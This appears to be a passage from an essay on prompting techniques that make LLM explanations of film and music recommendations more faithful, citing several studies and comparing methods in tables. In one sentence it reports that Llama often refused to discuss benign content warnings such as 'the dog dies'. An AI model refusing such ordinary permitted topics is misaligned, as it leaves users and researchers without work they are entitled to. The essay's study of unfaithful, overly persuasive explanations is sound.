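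*How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) illustrates how much such a prompt can hide. Oshchepkov and Tommasel trained three recommenders on music and film data. One based its recommendations on similar users, one used matrix factorisation, and one recommended the most popular items to everyone. GPT-4.1-mini explained the recommendations and graded the explanations from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. For comparison, it also graded sentences from fixed templates.

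For the popularity recommender, the template sentence mentioned the item's broad appeal, which was the real reason it was recommended. The template averaged 1.93 for music and 2.34 for films. When the prompt included the user's profile and history, the LLM's explanations averaged between 4.03 and 4.18, not far below the 4.15 to 4.51 for similar prompts with the two personalised recommenders. On transparency for music, the template scored 1.01, while the LLM's explanations scored between 3.40 and 3.71, even though they connected the item to personal tastes that had played no part in choosing it.

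The prompts described the recommendation as following overall trends, so some of the LLM's explanations may have mentioned popularity too. The scores also come from a single small model grading its own writing, so they are weak evidence about people. Still, they fit the earlier finding that personalised explanations helped ChatGPT's users only when the film was picked at random.

Oshchepkov and Tommasel suggest that designers could use such explanations as high-quality justifications for simple or opaque recommenders, though they also warn about overpersuasion. The suggestion is reasonable if the text only has to describe the item, but their own results are a reason not to follow it if the text has to explain why the system recommended the item.

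### Fixed steps that name aspects of the film

A prompt can require the model to assemble its explanation in stages:

> Step 1: pick the films in this user's history that are most relevant to *Stalker*. Step 2: list the main aspects of *Stalker*. Step 3: use both lists to explain the recommendation.

*Logic-Scaffolding* (Rahdari, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses three fixed steps because a single plain request often produced poor explanations. The method combines explanations built around an item's aspects with chain-of-thought prompting, so the model writes intermediate steps before the explanation.

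The steps make factual mistakes easier to trace. If the explanation calls *Stalker* fast-paced, a developer can see whether the mistake was already in the list of aspects or appeared when the model wrote the final sentence.

However, the LLM in this system doesn't choose the films, so a recommender that picked *Stalker* for its fame would lead to the same lists as one that picked it for its pace. Selecting the relevant films first also makes the explanation look better supported than it may be. Someone who had watched 40 romantic comedies as well as *Solaris*, *Moon*, *Arrival* and *Her* could receive the same explanation, because that step would drop the comedies.

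### Prompts adapted to a reader or a goal

Developers can also tell the model who will read the explanation and what it should achieve:

> The user occasionally watches films but doesn't know how recommender systems work. The goal is to make the system more transparent. Explain why it recommended *Stalker*.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, September 2026) tested 18 prompts. The recommender in the study follows links between users, films, genres, directors and other facts, and returns the path it took. For *Stalker*, the path might run from the user to *Solaris*, then to science fiction, then to *Stalker*. The prompts differed in the information they gave the LLM about the reader's knowledge, the goal of the explanation, the user's viewing history and the recommender's path.

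The model gpt-oss-120b used each prompt to explain 989 recommendations, and 14 LLMs rated all the explanations. A group of 216 people also rated a sample of the explanations from five of the prompts. Each person rated eight explanations from the same prompt, scoring them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction.

| What the prompt contained, besides the film | Average rating by people | Average rating by LLMs |
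|---|---|---|
| Non-expert reader, goal of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Non-expert reader, goal of transparency, viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Non-expert reader, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to a prompt that contained no information about the user's taste or the recommender. Without that information, the LLM made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Both people and LLMs gave the lowest ratings to the explanations based on the recommender's actual path.

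The top four prompts were rated similarly, and people disagreed a great deal about individual explanations, so the exact order of those prompts means little. The path explanations may have been rated low partly because they were short. They averaged about 28 words in a single sentence, and people generally rated longer explanations more highly (a correlation of 0.46). Participants also judged recommendations made for other people, whereas a real user might notice a made-up preference. Even so, the study is good evidence that developers can't use ratings to determine whether an explanation describes the recommender.

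Telling the LLM that transparency was the goal raised transparency ratings from both people and LLMs, but it didn't give the LLM any more information to disclose.

When a prompt included both the path and the viewing history, the LLM used the path but not the history. Wardatzky and colleagues suspect that the prompts had become too long and dense. They recommend keeping prompts short and checking the explanations for accuracy.

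Other developers have the LLM revise the explanation repeatedly. *Enhancing Recommendation Explanations through User-Centric Refinement* (2025) describes a system with three LLM roles. A planner decides which aspect of an explanation to improve, a refiner rewrites it, and a reflector evaluates their work and gives feedback. If each role takes one model call, each round adds three calls. The paper's goals include factual accuracy, personalisation and matching sentiment. An explanation could meet all three without mentioning anything that influenced the recommendation.

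### Asking the model to reason first

When the LLM itself chooses the film, a prompt can put the reason before the title:

> Describe what this user's viewing history suggests they like. Then recommend one of the five films.

A model can write the description before the title without special training, although developers can also train models to work this way. A reader can check whether the title fits the description, and the description can influence the title because it comes first.

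Of the four prompts Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared, the reasoning prompt scored highest on transparency (3.88 for music and 3.71 for films) and accuracy (4.81 and 4.60). But a separate recommender had already chosen the items, so the LLM's reasoning came after the recommendation and before the explanation. The result suggests that listing a user's preferences first helps an LLM keep its explanation consistent with them, but it is not evidence that such a list would influence which items an LLM chooses.

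When an LLM does choose, the history and the candidate list can still directly affect which title it picks. For example, list order affected the small Qwen model's choice of *Phineas and Ferb*.

A developer could add "base your choice only on your description", but the model might not follow that instruction. Removing the history before the model chooses is more reliable.

### Two calls with a profile between them

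The two-call method does this by splitting the work. One call turns the history into a short preference profile:

> A user has watched *Solaris*, *Moon*, *Arrival* and *Her*. Describe their taste in one sentence, without naming any films.

A new conversation then contains the profile but not the history:

> This user likes slow, thoughtful science fiction and stories about lonely people. Recommend one of these films: *Stalker*, *Heat*, *Ad Astra*, *Notting Hill*, *Mad Max: Fury Road*.

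Let $H$ be the viewing history, $C$ the candidate list, $z$ a profile and $i$ a film. The probability that the system recommends $i$ is

$$P(i\mid H,C)=\sum_z P(z\mid H)\,P(i\mid z,C).$$

In the reason-first prompt, the corresponding last factor depended on the history as well as the text. Here it depends only on the profile and the candidates. If the history changes to $H'$, the probability of recommending $i$ therefore changes by

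$$P(i\mid H,C)-P(i\mid H',C)=\sum_z\big[P(z\mid H)-P(z\mid H')\big]\,P(i\mid z,C).$$

The history affects recommendations only through the profile. Two users with completely different histories but the same profile have the same chance of being recommended *Stalker*. If removing *Her* from a user's history leaves their profile word for word the same, the removal can't change what the system recommends from that profile.

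This guarantee is stronger than any that a one-call prompt can offer, because it depends on what the developer sends to the model, not on how the model behaves. The developer can easily break it by including the user's age, location or earlier conversations in the recommending call, since the profile is then no longer the only information about the user.

Splitting the work also prevents the model from writing the profile to justify picking *Stalker* from the five candidates, because the profile call doesn't include them. When the model writes a rationale after choosing, it can tailor the rationale to the choice.

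#### Why a user can correct the profile

Researchers at Google proposed this design before LLMs could carry it out well. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) argued that recommenders should represent each user with a short text instead of an embedding. One component would write the text from the user's ratings or behaviour, and another would recommend items using only that text. The researchers call such a profile scrutable, meaning it is short and clear enough for the user to review and edit.

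If a user crosses out "because you like slow science fiction" in an ordinary rationale, that correction alone doesn't affect the recommender, because the rationale isn't one of its inputs. If the user corrects the profile instead, the recommender will base its next recommendation on the corrected version.

In one invented example, a user dislikes *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The system concludes that they don't like romantic comedies, films about World War II or complicated films, and its suggestions include *The Waterboy* and *Felon*. The user then explains that they dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics but enjoy more refined romantic comedies. The new suggestions include *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. Ratings alone would probably not have shown that the user disliked *The Hangover* without disliking romantic comedies in general.

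A user can also describe what they want to watch in future, which may be quite different from what they have watched. Someone who is tired of slow science fiction could write that down instead of deleting *Solaris* and *Moon* from their history and hoping the recommendations change.

#### What the profile costs in accuracy

A short profile leaves out most of the history. Radlinski and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty, because a longer profile can hold more information but takes more effort to read and correct.

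Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, 2024) measured the loss of accuracy on Amazon reviews of films and television and TripAdvisor reviews of hotels. They picked the five features that mattered most in each user's reviews, such as a hotel's pool, and gave Llama 2 or Mistral five reviews about each feature. The LLM then wrote a profile of at most 200 tokens, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict the user's star ratings from it. The table shows the typical error in stars, again with large misses counting for more.

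| Method | Films and television | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Profile written by Mistral | 0.941 | 0.804 |
| Profile written by Llama 2 | 0.944 | 0.804 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.925 | 0.786 |
| Similar users | 0.960 | 0.836 |
| Most popular items | 1.505 | 1.277 |

With Mistral's profiles, the error was about 2 per cent higher than with matrix factorisation, which learned from all the user's ratings. For films and television, the profiles had a slightly lower simple average error (0.679 against 0.686). The profiles therefore lose little accuracy, and people can read them. But GPT-2 had been trained on ratings, so the result doesn't show how well an LLM without that training would recommend from a profile.

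*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) used prompts alone and got a less encouraging result. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a paragraph about each user from 50 films in their history, then predicted scores for 100 other films. The film the user watched next ranked, on average, between 19th and 21st among 50 films of a similar kind, compared with about 25th in a random order. The researchers had chosen the other films to be about equally popular, which made the task harder than usual. Even so, this small model could predict little from the profiles about which film a person would watch.

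#### Whether corrections work

Ramos and colleagues tested corrections by having Mistral add a new preference to the profiles of 200 users who hadn't mentioned it. The share of top-ten items with the chosen feature rose in every sample they drew.

Zhou and colleagues tested a much wider range of edits. They took 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", and added a sentence to the profiles of ten users asking for more or less of each. Every list contained 50 films to which the topic applied and 50 to which it didn't. If $R$ is the set of films with the topic and $N$ the set without it, they measured

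$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the film from }R\text{ ranks above the film from }N}{|R|\times|N|}.$$

Asking for more of a topic raised this share by 0.048 on average, or about 119 of the 2,500 pairs switching in the requested direction. Asking for less lowered it by 0.027, or about 67 pairs. The average moved in the requested direction for 89 of the 94 topics when the user asked for more and for 76 when they asked for less. Having an LLM rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, probably because rewriting removed statements that conflicted with the new one.

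So users can steer such a system, but only slightly. The count also leaves out 53 content warnings that the researchers dropped because Llama often refused to discuss or misinterpreted them.

A correction can also affect the rest of the user's preferences, and one of Zhou and colleagues' results suggests that this effect is larger than they describe. When a user asked for more of a topic and the film they watched next was one of the 50 with that topic, its average rank among those films fell from 21st to between 24th and 25th, which is close to random. This average comes from only 100 cases, but it suggests that the new sentence can outweigh much of the earlier profile.

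#### Why the profile still doesn't show how the model chose

The profile is the only information about the user that the model gets when it makes recommendations, but a reader can't tell what the model did with it. *SteerEval*, for example, prompts an LLM to score films and also tests a ranker that places a film higher the closer the embedding of its description is to the embedding of the profile.

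When Zhou and colleagues added to the profile that the user did not want to see a topic, this ranker moved films with that topic up the list. The average share rose by 0.047, almost as much as it did in the LLM's rankings when the user asked for more. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, brings the profile closer to films about it. A user who wrote that they didn't want to see a dog die would then be shown more films in which a dog dies, even though their profile was accurate.

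The LLM usually moved films in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Asking for less of a genre lowered the share by 0.065 on average, while asking for less of something covered by a content warning lowered it by only 0.017. For films in which the dog dies, the change was 0.001. The model had only each film's title and a short description, which often seem not to have been enough to identify the films the request applied to. When the researchers added that information to the descriptions, the average reduction across all topics grew from 0.027 to 0.168. The user could not have seen from the profile that the model lacked this information.

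The profile can also be wrong about the user. Ramos and colleagues noticed that the LLMs sometimes added actors and characters that the reviews hadn't mentioned, which can introduce errors. Most of the users' reviews were positive, so most profiles contained only likes. The trained model had difficulty when the researchers added a dislike to a profile.

In the film example, even an accurate profile doesn't show which preference led to *Stalker*. The profile mentions both slow science fiction and stories about lonely people, and either could have led to the recommendation. A developer can find out by deleting each phrase in turn and running the recommending call again. Two phrases give only four versions of the profile, while an exact calculation over a history of 20 films needs more than a million versions of the history. The short profile therefore greatly reduces the number of runs, but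 the developer still needs them to measure each phrase's effect.

List order and a film's fame can still influence the recommending call. Scoring each film in a separate call removes the effect of list order, but 100 films then require 100 calls. Without separate scoring, the method adds only one call, which later recommendations can skip if the system reuses the profile.

### Shuffling the candidates

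To check whether list order decided a particular recommendation, a developer can send the same prompt several times with the candidates rearranged:

> Recommend one of these films: *Ad Astra*, *Notting Hill*, *Mad Max: Fury Road*, *Stalker*, *Heat*.

The developer can put each of the five films in every position once with five prompts, moving the top film to the bottom each time. This avoids testing all 120 possible orders. If the model picks *Stalker* in all five prompts, the recommendation doesn't depend on its being listed first. If the model always picks the film at the top, position is deciding the result.

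Rotating the list keeps most films next to the same neighbours. *Heat* comes straight after *Stalker* in four of the five orders, so the developer couldn't separate the effect of *Stalker*'s position from the effect of having *Heat* below it. Random shuffles avoid this but take more runs. The developer would also need to repeat each order if the software samples its answers at random.

A recommendation can be stable without being personal. A model that always picked the film with the best reviews would pass this test, but its explanation about slow science fiction would still be wrong. Sending the same shuffled lists with a different user's history would help show whether the recommendation depends on the user's taste or the film's reputation.

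An application can also use the shuffled runs to choose the film, for instance by recommending the one that wins most often. This makes the recommendation less dependent on order but harder to explain. If *Stalker* wins three runs and *Ad Astra* two, the recommendation comes from the vote, which a rationale from any single run can't describe. The rationales from the three *Stalker* runs may also differ, since a model's explanations can vary between runs of an identical prompt, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

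### Asking what would change the choice, then changing it

A prompt can also ask the model for a claim that someone can test:

> You recommended *Stalker*. What is the smallest change to the viewing history that would have led you to recommend a different film from the list? Name that film.

Suppose the model replies that it would have recommended *Notting Hill* if the user hadn't watched *Solaris* and *Moon*. The developer deletes those two titles and runs the original recommendation prompt again.

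"Because you like slow science fiction" is compatible with almost any later recommendation because it doesn't specify what the model would have recommended to anyone else. The claim about *Solaris* and *Moon* specifies what the model would recommend without those two films. If the model still picks *Stalker* in most runs after they are removed, the claim was wrong. If it switches to *Ad Astra*, the claim was right that the two films mattered but wrong about what the model would recommend instead. Because the request turned the rationale into a prediction, the developer can check it without trusting the model's account of itself.

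As a control, the developer can restore *Solaris* and *Moon* and delete *Arrival* and *Her* instead. If *Notting Hill* wins just as often, the films the model named had no special importance, and perhaps any shorter history would have had the same effect.

The model should also have to name a small change. Anyone could predict that a user with four romantic comedies in their history would get *Notting Hill*, so getting that right isn't evidence that the model has information about its own choices. The developer can give another LLM the same question and see whether it does equally well.

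Untrained models may often fail, as Qwen3 8B did when asked to predict the effect of removing a hint. With this technique, a wrong prediction is still useful, because the developer then knows not to rely on the model's other reasons.

A correct prediction confirms the explanation only for the edit the developer ran. The sample prompt asks about the viewing history, so the answer couldn't reveal that *Stalker* also needed to be first in the candidate list. The developer has to ask about list order separately or shuffle the candidates.

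### When the request for a reason changes the answer

A developer who runs these checks should keep the rest of the prompt the same, including any request for an explanation, because that request alone can change which film the model picks.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies by Huang and colleagues (2023) and McMillan and colleagues (2025) as evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. Chua and Evans (2025) found that even adding "Please answer this question" can lower accuracy. A fall in accuracy means that some answers changed, but answers can also change while accuracy stays the same, because some could improve while others get worse.

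Work on recommendation provides related evidence, including the Kuaishou model that did worse on adverts when it reasoned first, until it had further training. Wardatzky and colleagues also asked their 14 LLM judges whether each film was a good recommendation for the user. The prompts for a given recommendation differed only in the explanation they contained, and every judge's ratings depended on it. Across the 18 kinds of explanation, DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 out of 5, and Claude's, which varied least, ranged from 1.74 to 2.55. Another system had chosen the films, but the result shows that an explanation can change an LLM's rating of the same film.

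A developer can measure how asking for a reason affects a model's recommendations. In a hypothetical example, a model picks *Stalker* in 40 of 100 runs when the prompt asks only for a title, and in 60 of 100 when it also asks for a reason. The 20-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about 14 points.

Asking for a reason may change what the model recommends. This is a problem when a developer adds "explain why" to investigate a system that usually returns only titles, but not when the application always shows a reason, because users then receive the explained recommendation. To investigate a titles-only system, it is better to get the title first and ask for the reason in a follow-up message that includes the original prompt. The request then can't have influenced the choice, although the reason becomes a post-hoc explanation.

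This solution doesn't work for reason-first prompts, because removing the reason would remove part of what produced the recommendation. The two-call method largely avoids the problem, since the profile is a normal part of the system and the call that makes the recommendation can return just a title.

The table compares the techniques. Added calls are those a technique needs beyond the single call that returns a title. Where a separate recommender chooses the film, they are the calls needed in addition to running that recommender.

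| Technique | What a reader can check | What stays unknown | Added calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason after the choice | Whether the statements about the user and the film are true | Whether anything mentioned affected the choice | 1 |
| Fixed steps that name aspects | Which past films and aspects the explanation uses, and where a factual error began | Whether the recommender used any of them | 1 to 3 |
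| Prompt adapted to a reader or goal | Whether the text suits the reader, and whether its facts match the prompt | Whether a more convincing text is a more accurate one | 1, plus about 3 for each round of refinement |
| Reason first, in one call | Whether the title fits the reason | How far the history and list order affected the title directly | None, but the reply is longer |
| Profile and recommendation in two calls | All the information about the user that the recommending call received, and the effect of editing it | How the model used the profile, and how much list order and fame mattered | 1, or none if the system reuses the profile |
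| Shuffled candidates | Whether the choice depends on list order | What causes a choice that stays the same | 4 for five orders, more with repeats |
| Asking what would change the choice, then running it | Whether a specific prediction comes true | Causes that the prediction didn't mention | 1, plus about 60 for 30 runs of each prompt |
| Running with and without a request for a reason | How much the request changes the recommendations | Why it changes them | About 200 for 100 runs of each prompt |
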